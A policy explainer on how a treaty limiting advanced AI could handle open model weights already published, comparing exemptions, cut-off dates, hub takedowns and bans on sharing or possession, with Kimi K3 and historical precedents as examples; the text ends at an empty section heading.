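# How an AI treaty could treat model weights that are already public

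## Published weights, copies and the date of a treaty

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of files of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

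Researchers and campaigners have proposed international treaties that would limit advanced AI, for instance by capping the size of training runs. Many models would already be public when such a treaty began. Hugging Face, the site where developers typically publish them, holds more than three million, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey. On some tests, the best of them match leading closed models after two to five months. The drafters of a treaty therefore have to decide whether people may continue to download, keep, run and alter models that were public before it.

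### What a download gives its holder

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, which people who download the trained model don't have to repeat. According to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an explainer in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), they can run the model on a private computer or server and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to suit a particular task.

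A company that sells access to a closed model sees the requests coming in, and it can block a customer or retire the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the publisher, on a machine disconnected from the internet, and can also strip out the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safety training by accident.

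They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The publisher can stop downloads from its own page by deleting it, but every copy already taken is an ordinary set of files that still works and that its holder can copy again.

Licences do little to change this. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Some licences do not restrict the spread of copies.

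### Kimi K3, from July to November 2026

Kimi K3 is a large model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot AI's countdown page on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3* (2026), showed 1,821 users waiting for the model hours before its release. The company published the weights on 27 July 2026. That day, Willison (2026) recorded their size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They fit on a two-terabyte drive, and downloading them over a steady one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours.

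The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the weights for free. Its main conditions concern commercial use and attribution. For example, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. The licence has no clause for withdrawing this permission. It does require users to obey applicable law, so anyone who broke a national ban implementing a treaty would also breach the licence, though that adds little to the ban.

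Along with Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot released a technical report and parts of its own software for running the model at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. This makes it easier for others to host the model.

Copies followed almost at once. By 28 July AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* page pointed to a mirror, that is, a further copy of the same files under another account. It also offered K3 in a format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on the user's own hardware. By 29 July DD54, in *Kimi K3*, had reposted Moonshot's full description of the model, including its test results: 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE, against 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (A reposted description is no proof of reposted weights.)

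Much of the early work on K3 went into making it smaller, because few people could run it. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* judged that K3 would need a powerful server with several graphics processors, and predicted that cloud providers and larger companies would offer it first. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. The day after the release, AtomicChat had a version of about 1,009 gigabytes online and was preparing one of 540. Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* and GrEarl's *Kimi K3 GGUF* were online by 29 July, and qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF* by 19 August.

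The smallest of these with a stated size came from a single user, vcruz305, whose *Kimi K3 GGUF*, available by 22 August, takes up 330 gigabytes, about a fifth of the original. The uploader reported running it on three of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machines, where it produced roughly 6 to 12 tokens (word fragments) a second and could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with about a million for the full model. The uploader also reported that it matched the full model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and scored 79.5 per cent against 85 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These scores deserve some caution because the uploader ran the tests and had not yet published the compression method, and the file averages less than one bit per weight. The uploader also found that the small version's most likely next token matched the full model's only about 74 per cent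 of the time.

People can also use K3 without having a copy of its weights. Featherless, a firm that sells access to open models, was serving K3 by 8 September and promised its customers that it kept no logs.

All these copies are publicly visible, and most are on one site. However, the licence allows anyone to put the files on another hub or share them by torrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users' machines, with no central server to switch off. A copy on a private disk leaves no public trace. The number of public models is also growing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released the weights of K3's successor by 5 November, about fourteen weeks after K3.

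### What the download figures count

No single figure covers all copies of K3. Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each page, so the 909 monthly downloads shown on vcruz305's page in August are for that version alone. Figures for comparable models suggest the scale. The download counter for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, an earlier and smaller model, stood at 5.35 million at the end of April 2026. GLM-5.3, a rival from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had about 410,000 downloads within thirty days of its release on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

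However, the number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of people who hold a model. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face logs requests for certain files, so one user or automated tool can add many downloads, and some ways of fetching a model register as two downloads. The counter also misses every copy that one holder passes to another off the site.

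Counts of derivatives have a similar weakness. A derivative may be a fine-tuned model with new skills, a merger of several models or a compressed copy, and all the K3 versions described above are conversions or compressions. The largest family grew from Qwen, a series of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. 凤凰网科技 reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 some months earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *How Alibaba's Qwen Overtook Meta And Google In The Open AI Race*. The two totals are unlikely to have been counted the same way. Even by the lower count, a rule naming only the original release would miss most of the files in circulation.

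### Four acts, and which of them are over

"Published weights" involve several kinds of conduct that a treaty could address separately. A developer has already released the model, sites offer the files to others, people possess copies, and people use the model or train it further.

Suppose a treaty enters into force, and so begins to bind states, on 1 January 2028, and for simplicity that its members' national laws take effect the same day. Moonshot released K3 on 27 July 2026. A fine for that release would be retroactive in the strict sense, because it would attach a new legal consequence to an act completed seventeen months before the rule began. Moonshot could do nothing in 2028 to comply, because it cannot unpublish the model.

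If Hugging Face still hosts K3 on 2 January 2028, the new rule applies to that hosting, and the company can comply by taking the page down. Someone who downloaded K3 in August 2026 and still has it on a disk in 2028 can comply with a possession ban by deleting the files. The 2026 download would remain lawful, but keeping the copy after the ban began would be a breach. A company that fine-tunes K3 in March 2028 performs a new act, even though the weights predate the rule.

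A rough test of whether a rule is retroactive is whether the person can still obey it. By that test, a penalty for having released the weights is retroactive and the other three rules are not. People may still find a possession ban unfair, since they obtained the files lawfully and may have built a business on them. That complaint is about expectations and property, which the law treats separately from strict retroactivity.

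A treaty that banned possession from a certain day, with no exception, would cover old copies as well as new ones. Opponents of a ban may therefore overstate their case if they argue that old models must be exempt because laws should not apply retroactively. Allowing old copies would take a deliberate exemption. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule, either wholly or on conditions. The exemption could cover a model in every form, or only the files that existed on the chosen day. Under the narrower version, a compressed copy of K3 made in 2028 would not be exempt, even if it involved no new training.

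### From signature to entry into force

States usually sign a treaty well before it binds them. A signature signals that a state means to join, and ordinarily obliges it only not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty's text sets the condition for its entry into force, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. A state that joins later is bound from the later date when the treaty takes effect for that state.

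A treaty can take years to enter into force after it opens for signature. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in September 2017 and entered into force in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. At the 2026 pace of releases, a forty-month gap would allow many new open-weight models to be published and give anyone worried about a coming ban time to download the old ones.

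This is why the cut-off date, which separates exempt models from regulated ones, need not be the day the treaty takes effect. Suppose that states sign the imagined treaty on 1 June 2027, it takes effect on 1 January 2028, and a developer publishes a model in between, in September. If the cut-off is the day the treaty takes effect, the model counts as old and gets whatever exemption old models have. If the cut-off is the day of signature, hosts must remove the model once the treaty takes effect. Neither choice is retroactive so long as nobody punishes the September release itself. The earlier cut-off also removes much of the reason to rush a release. K3 was published before both dates, so moving the cut-off between them would not affect it.

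A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear treaty, so it binds none of them. K3's publisher, Moonshot, is in China, and its main host, Hugging Face, is an American company. If the United States joined an AI treaty and China stayed out, the US government would have to stop Hugging Face from offering K3, while Moonshot could go on offering it from a server in Beijing. Even inside a member state, the duty falls on the government first. Companies and private holders are usually bound only once national law applies the duty to them.

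Drafters have four broad answers to choose from, and none of them depends on punishing a past release.

- They can exempt models released before a cut-off date and regulate only what comes after.
- They can ban the hosting or sharing of published weights, and perhaps their possession too.
- They can let people go on using old models but cap how much further training anyone may give them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, proposed in its draft agreement of November 2025.
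- They can leave the copies alone, and instead control the chips that run large models or prepare society for their misuse.

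## Exempting models released before a cut-off date

A treaty could create this exemption in one sentence, stating that its limits do not apply to model weights that were publicly available before a given date. If that date were 1 June 2027, companies could go on hosting Kimi K3 and selling access to it, and nobody would have to delete their copies. Negotiators could decide separately whether to let people train K3 further.

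### Why drafters might leave old models alone

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. Moonshot could not do the same with K3, because so many other people hold the weights. The researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that open-weight models also cross borders through decentralised channels that are often impossible to monitor.

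A ban on old copies would therefore leave many of them in place, so exempting them sacrifices less than it seems to. An exemption may also make the treaty easier to enforce, because few organisations can train a model near the frontier and inspectors could concentrate on those. Under a possession ban, governments would be responsible for the contents of every private disk in their territory, and whenever a hidden copy was discovered, it would be unclear whether the government had cheated or had simply not known.

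Many people have also built on these models in good faith. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to thirty times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, and will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws.

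The OpenRouter figure comes from a single service, whose customers may be unusually keen to shop around for cheap models. But it leaves out everyone who runs a model on private hardware, and the congressional report warns that such data could drastically understate use. The figure also doesn't measure how attached people are to any particular model. Companies change models often, and a period of notice might be enough if they had a lawful replacement. They might not have one under a strict cap on new training, because nobody could release a successor.

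An exemption might also persuade more states to join. Loke and Casper point out that the American and Chinese governments both regard open models as a source of innovation and growth. When officials in Washington were considering restrictions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad ones, according to Lawfare. A government would plausibly give up models that don't exist yet more readily than models its companies use every day. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from debates about domestic policy, not treaty talks. An exemption could also put some people off. The best open-weight models of 2026 are largely Chinese, and the congressional report already treats American reliance on them as a danger. Its readers may not welcome a treaty that preserves that reliance and stops American developers from releasing anything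 better.

These arguments support some exemptions better than others. Public weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason not to ban possession. It is a weaker reason to exempt hosting, because a large hosting site can delete a page in minutes, and no reason to exempt further training, which is a new act. The arguments also assume that the most capable exempt model poses tolerable risks, which depends on what today's open-weight models can do.

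### Express exemptions, silence and delays

A treaty can spare old models without mentioning them. Whether it does so depends on its verbs.

PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have governments license large training runs. Both limits apply to future training. K3 is already trained, and running it involves no further training, so a treaty that limited only training would leave it lawful everywhere without explicitly exempting it.

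Silence has the opposite effect if the treaty prohibits possession. One early draft treaty for a global cap on compute (the processing power used to train and run models) would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold. The threshold starts at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure the size of a training run. The draft contains no exception for existing systems, so read literally, it would oblige member states to make people delete any that are above the threshold.

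It would reach a long way down, too. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, which uses all its weights for every token, a standard approximation of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 10 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just over the line. Compressed to four bits per weight, such a model takes up about five gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

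The draft would enter into force sixty days after the second state ratified it, so holders in those two states could have about two months to comply. It would also require states to have emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and its example is withdrawing access through the developer's programming interface. That works for a model that only its developer holds, but the draft has no corresponding measure for weights already on other people's machines. This suggests that its possession ban may not have been written with such weights in mind.

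An express exemption removes doubt about whether the treaty covers models released before the cut-off date. It can also set conditions, such as no further training or no transfer to non-members, which a treaty that does not mention these models cannot do.

People often call a delay grandfathering, but unlike an exemption, it only postpones the rule for older models. Suppose a treaty banned hosting from 1 January 2028 but gave hosts of older models until 1 January 2029. Hugging Face could offer K3 for one extra year and would then have to take it down.

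### What European law asks of older models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the developers who put models such as those behind chatbots on the market. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but paragraph 3 of *Article 111* gives providers of models that were on the market before that day until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed several other parts of the Act but did not change this deadline, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

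Some duties are hard to meet for a model trained years ago. The developer may not know everything that went into the training data, for instance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of older models need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this isn't possible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The European Commission (2025) requires them to disclose and justify each such gap. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found the final version more explicit about what providers of older models must do and what they need not do.

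The EU applies its rules to older models, but it gives developers two years to comply and waives requirements that nobody can now meet. This approach could suit a treaty that required documents and risk assessments from developers. It would be much less useful for a prohibition, which has no easier version that an old model could satisfy. A delay would only postpone when hosts and holders must comply.

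The Act's duties also fall on the provider, so a person who merely keeps an old model on a disk has none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to order it to recall a model from the market. A recall could end all access to a closed model, but it would remove an open-weight model only from the developer's own page and service.

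Any exemption raises the question of how much a model can change before it counts as a new one, which the guidelines also address. The two-year delay covers an older model for its entire lifecycle. Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification makes a significant difference. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute of the original training. This matters little for old models in the EU, because the delay ends in 2027. The same tests would be generous in a permanent exemption, because a developer could keep improving an exempt model under its old date, and an outsider could use nearly a third of the original training compute to modify it without losing the exemption.

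### Two American exemptions for open weights

The United States has twice exempted open-weight models from a policy on advanced AI. Both exemptions depended on whether the weights were public, regardless of when they were released.

The more recent example is in a White House framework for testing advanced models, which officials presented to AI companies on 4 August 2026. Companies can voluntarily give the government a model for up to thirty days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework seems to cover only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, and that officials had not clearly defined either term. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models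 after release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told the companies this would exempt Chinese models too.

All of this comes from people who attended the meeting or knew of it. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, cited people familiar with the matter who said that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. This is compatible with the Axios account if the review would come before a new release and the sentence about released models protects only those already out.

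The framework is a weak precedent for a treaty. It is voluntary, so the government gives up no control over a model by exempting it. The framework does show what the US government preferred in August 2026, but those preferences may not be settled, since by November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan that the framework's exemption could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* called banning open models a terrible idea but argued that this is no reason to free their developers from a duty to reduce risks. That is a good argument against a standing exemption for all open models, which would let a developer escape review of a future model by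 publishing it. It is much weaker against an exemption for old models alone, because a model that is already out can no longer be reviewed before release.

The earlier American text, a rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025, controlled the export of advanced chips and certain closed model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, notes that it excluded models with publicly released weights and so left most open-source development outside the controls. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

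Its threshold is still relevant to treaty drafters. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted those less capable than the best open-weight model, because requiring a licence to export weights protects nothing if the customer can download a better model for free.

The same approach would cause trouble in a treaty. If members agreed to prohibit only models more capable than the best published one, a developer in a non-member state could raise the limit for everybody by publishing a stronger model. A fixed date avoids this because a later release by an outsider does not change which models are exempt.

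### The rush before the date

A fixed cut-off date that is known in advance gives developers a strong reason to release models just before it. If the date were 1 January 2028, for example, models published in December 2027 would stay lawful, while those published a month later would not.

Developers could gain a lot by releasing a model before the cut-off. Newer models usually overtake an open-weight model within months, but if a treaty stopped stronger successors, the last exempt models would remain the best that anyone could lawfully download, perhaps for many years. Their developers could sell support and access throughout that time. A government that expected to lose from the treaty might also encourage its companies to release their best models before the cut-off.

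Even if nobody hurries, the exempt stock grows while diplomats talk. If Moonshot kept up its pace from K3 to K3.1 Pro, it alone would publish about twelve successive models in the forty months that the nuclear ban treaty took to enter into force. All of them would be exempt if the cut-off were the day of entry into force. (The pace may well change, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

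A recent change in EU law shows how a delay can unintentionally increase the number of exempt systems. Article 111 sets a deadline for general-purpose models, but it exempts high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, if they are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. These systems lose the exemption if their design later changes significantly, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but it moved when the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in January 2027 would have had to meet the rules under the original text, but is now exempt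 unless its design changes significantly.

Postponing the high-risk rules exempted another sixteen to twenty-four months of products, because the exemption now refers to the day the rules begin to apply. Nothing suggests that companies timed their launches to benefit, and the lesson is mainly about drafting. The deadline for older general-purpose models uses a fixed calendar date, 2 August 2025, to define which models count as older, and the same amendment did not change that group.

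### The exempt magazines of 1994

American gun law offers better evidence of an actual rush. In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture, sale and possession of certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. It exempted every gun and magazine made before the law took effect.

Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper evaluated the ban's first years for the research arm of the US Justice Department. They found that manufacturers produced more than twice as many of the targeted guns in 1994 as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. Prices rose by about half while Congress debated the bill, because buyers and dealers bet that exempt guns would become scarce. Prices fell again once the bill became law, because manufacturers had produced enough guns to prevent a shortage.

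Koper's second evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons afterwards fell by 17 to 72 per cent in the six cities with suitable data. But through at least the late 1990s, the use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose in the places he could examine, and this offset the fall.

Koper attributed the ban's failure on magazines largely to the exemption. By an industry estimate, Americans already had some 25 million large magazines in 1995. Importers brought in about 4.8 million more by 2000, which was legal because foreign factories had made them before the ban. They had permission to bring in about 47 million. Koper concluded that he could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decade's decline in gun violence. He also stressed that any effect would take years to show because the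 exempt stock was so large. The ban expired in September 2004, before enough time had passed.

The detail about imports applies most directly to model weights. An exemption that depends only on when an item was made also covers items abroad, which can keep arriving. If a treaty exempted all weights published before its cut-off, residents of a member state could lawfully keep downloading them from non-members indefinitely. The number of copies inside the treaty's territory would then grow even though no one had released anything new.

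In other respects, weights are a harder case than magazines. Each magazine serves one gun at a time and eventually wears out, so a smaller exempt stock would have meant fewer large magazines in criminal hands. A model file costs almost nothing to copy and does not wear out, so a million extra copies of K3 add little to what a determined person could already get. The risk depends on the most capable model in the exempt stock, and a single release the week before the deadline could give everyone access to a more capable one. Limiting a rush to a few developers would therefore not be enough if one of them had the best model.

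However, a factory can quickly make more of a gun it already produces, while a developer must train a much stronger model before publishing it, which takes months and a great many chips. A short notice period would mostly lead developers to publish models they had already trained but kept private. With several years' notice, they could train new models to publish before the cut-off date.

### Setting the date in the past

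The usual way to prevent a rush to release models before the cut-off is to set a date that has already passed when people learn of it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which is separate from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, uses a cut-off date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five nuclear powers it recognises have all joined. They may keep their arsenals but promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, while all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, and entered into force in March 1970.

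Five states met the test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. No other state could join them by testing a bomb during the ratification period, and the date has kept the group closed for more than half a century. India tested a device in 1974 and has never had the status. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, but they still qualified.

Some states outside the class still acquired nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and India has long objected that it divides states unfairly by an accident of timing. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It is disputed how many other states would have built weapons without the treaty.

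The date also did not limit the exempt arsenals. The treaty exempts five countries, not the particular warheads they had in 1967, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until it peaked at around 70,000 in 1986. An AI treaty could make the same mistake by exempting companies that had published models before the cut-off, or "the Kimi series" as a whole. To avoid this, it would have to exempt individually identified models.

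Suppose governments open negotiations in June 2027 and announce a past cut-off date, exempting only models published before 1 January 2027. A company that wants to publish a stronger model in September 2027 to win customers then loses most of its reason to hurry, because hosts and cloud companies in member states will later have to drop the model.

The September model is still public, though, and if the treaty takes effect in 2030, people will have had more than two years to copy it. Old models were exempted because nobody can recall them, and nobody can recall this one either. The earlier date removes the legal reward for a late release but does not remove the copies. It would not deter a developer who wanted the model to survive the treaty, whether out of conviction or because a government wanted it to. Nuclear tests differ in this respect, since India's test in 1974 gave no other state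 a bomb.

A past date also means that members need another rule for models published after the cut-off but before the treaty enters into force. The longer negotiations last, the more of these models there will be. Users will have built on them too, and governments will come under pressure to exempt them by adopting a later cut-off. If people expect that, the incentive to rush releases returns.

The treaty also needs to define which event must fall before the cut-off date. The AI Act goes by the date a provider placed the model on the market, so models that some developers had trained but not yet released by August 2025 counted as new. The European Commission invited those developers to come forward and explain when they would comply. A treaty would do well to use the date of publication similarly, because a release usually leaves public traces, whereas outsiders have to take a developer's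 word for the day a training run ended.

### A halt during negotiations

States could also agree to ban the publication of new weights above some threshold while they negotiate. Unlike an earlier cut-off date, this would prevent the spread of copies that would later have to be recalled.

Compliance would be unusually easy to observe. Developers publish weights so that other people will find them, so other governments would learn of a breach almost at once. After K3 was released, other users had put converted versions and a mirror online within a day or so. Leaks and thefts are exceptions, because it may be hard to tell whether a government failed to prevent the release or arranged it.

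A halt on publishing weights during negotiations would be difficult to agree. Signing a treaty creates a duty that might cover a mass release before ratification, but that duty begins only at the end of the negotiations and applies only to those who sign. A halt would have to start earlier and include at least the United States and China. Loke and Casper suggest that the two governments begin with a technical working group on open-weight models and leave a formal treaty for later. Such a group could propose a halt, but neither side has much reason to stop publishing while the other continues. A halt would also hurt some companies more than others. Companies such as Moonshot compete by publishing, while closed developers would keep selling access and might be content for the talks to drag on.

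A halt on releases would not stop training, so if it collapsed after two years, developers could publish everything they had kept back at once. Halting training as well would prevent this, but that would be nearly the same as adopting the treaty itself.

### A closed list of exempt models

Instead of naming a date, members could attach to the treaty a list of the models they exempt. Publishing a model before a certain date would then not exempt it unless the members agreed. They could leave out a model they considered too dangerous, even if it was old.

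The list of exempt models could be short. When the EU's guidelines appeared in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have passed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The total was about 330 at most, including closed models, and has certainly grown since. Negotiators have managed longer annexes, and a higher threshold would shorten the list.

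Identifying the models is harder than counting them. The exact method is to use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Altering a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it validates model files with hashes, Uren reports. A host could automatically check an upload against the list.

An exemption that listed exact files by their hashes would make compressed versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 unlawful, because their hashes don't match those of the original files. These are the versions that people with modest hardware can run, and they are, if anything, slightly worse than the original. An exemption that listed models by name, with "Kimi K3" covering every conversion of it, would be fairer to those users. But someone would then have to decide whether a given file is only a conversion of K3 or a version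 that somebody has trained further and labelled as a conversion. Hosts cannot tell from the file name, and the original developer, who could best judge, may be in a state outside the treaty.

The list would also shift the rush for exemptions to the treaty negotiations. Each government would want its own companies' models included, and a model with millions of users by the final session would be awkward to leave off. The members would therefore still need to agree early on a cut-off date for new entries. They would also need a rule against hosting or holding models left off the list, which would be difficult to enforce against copies that have already spread.

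## Banning the hosting, sharing or possession of published weights

A treaty that does not exempt a published model has to restrict what people can do with it. The narrowest rule would require large sites to take down the models on an official list. A broader rule would ban anyone from sharing the weights, and the broadest would ban possessing them.

In the examples below, the treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028, the United States and Britain have joined but China has not, and Kimi K3 is on the list.

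### Takedowns at large hubs

Only a few companies would have to act under a takedown rule. Each member state would define which hubs count as large, perhaps by monthly visitors, and send them the list. Hugging Face would then delete Moonshot's K3 page and the pages where AtomicChat, Unsloth and others offer compressed versions. People who already had the files could keep, use and share them, and small sites could go on offering them.

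Stopping other accounts from reposting the model is harder than deleting those pages, because the hub has to recognise K3 in files that other people upload.

Hashes work less well for a list of banned models than for a list of exempt ones. Changing a file changes its hash, so a ban that identifies models by hash would not cover an altered copy. With an exemption list, the altered copy would just lose its exemption.

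A search by name would catch more, because people who compress K3 put "Kimi K3" in the title so that others can find it. After a ban they could rename the file, but strangers would then also struggle to find it unless the uploader shared the new name elsewhere.

The hub could also compare the weights themselves. Compression rounds the numbers, and light fine-tuning usually moves them only a little, so the result still resembles the original. Someone could disguise the resemblance, though. A simple block of a neural network turns an input x into an output

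y = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. Let P be a matrix that only shuffles the order of a list, so that its transpose Pᵀ restores the order. Then

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = y.

The shuffled file can differ from the old one at almost every position and still be the same model. It contains all the rows of W₁ in a different order, so a hub could match them to the rows in the old file, but only with a purpose-built tool.

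Another method is to run the suspect file and compare its output with K3's. The test would have to recognise even the smallest compressed version of K3, which often differs from the full model on the next token. It would also have to avoid flagging unrelated models, which agree with K3 on many easy tokens (any good model will continue "once upon a" with "time"). The hub would need hardware to run the suspect files.

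None of these methods determines when an altered copy stops being K3. If the list covers everything derived from K3, it includes models that may be harmless, such as a customer service model that a company trained from K3. If the list covers only conversions, people can get around the ban with a little extra training.

The hub duty would also leave K3 on servers in China. Moonshot could offer it from Beijing, Alibaba could host it on its large hub, ModelScope, and Americans could lawfully download it from either. Member governments could order internet providers to block a foreign hub, but that would cut off access to thousands of lawful models along with the few prohibited ones.

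### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. The sale does not reduce the number of firms a government would have to order to take models down, because Hugging Face was already a single American company.

Nvidia's ownership changes what the owner has to lose. Nvidia needs export licences from Washington to sell its best chips in some countries, so the US government can press it informally. It also has the money and engineers to build matching tools. But that doesn't mean it would be a willing enforcer.

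Hugging Face's new owner sells the chips on which people run open models, and it signed the industry letter against broad restrictions, so it has good reason to lobby for a short list. Developers who distrust the new owner might also put copies on other hubs in advance, which would make an order to Hugging Face less effective.

Web hosts commonly log which account or internet address downloaded a file. If a treaty banned possession, a court could order Nvidia to hand over any such logs from its site, which would give investigators somewhere to start.

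### A ban on passing weights on

A redistribution ban would apply to everyone in the member states. A small site could no longer offer K3, and a researcher could not send it to a colleague at another university. Torrent users would be especially likely to break the ban, even if they only wanted a copy, because the usual software uploads pieces of a file while it is still downloading the rest.

Investigators would examine particular files in individual cases, so they would have time for the slower comparisons of weights and behaviour. People could still compress K3 for their own use but could not publish the result.

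Drafters would have to define "passing on" carefully. A company that runs K3 on rented servers puts the weights on a cloud provider's machines. If that counts as passing them on, the company could not change providers. If it doesn't, people could hand over copies by loading K3 onto a rented server and giving someone else the password.

The ban would not by itself end commercial services. Featherless already has K3 and sends its customers text from the model, not the weights, so it could keep selling access for years. A treaty meant to stop this would also have to prohibit selling access.

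It would also not cover downloads from abroad. If someone in Ohio downloads K3 from Moonshot in Beijing, only Moonshot is sharing the weights, and it is outside the treaty. Member states would need to ban importing the weights.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed an import ban in January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His bill would have prohibited imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Violators would have faced the penalties in export-control law, which go up to twenty years in prison for wilful violations. On a broad reading, downloading DeepSeek's weights from China would have been a crime. It is less clear how the bill would have applied to a copy on an American server, and an import ban does not obviously cover a copy that someone already has.

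Congress did not pass the bill, and the measures under discussion in 2026, such as a disclosure rule, were milder. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports policy analyst Dean Ball's prediction that the administration might instead create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. The article objects that this would be protectionism without the usual burden of proof. Such pressure could influence companies with legal departments but would hardly affect someone running K3 at home.

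### A ban on keeping a copy

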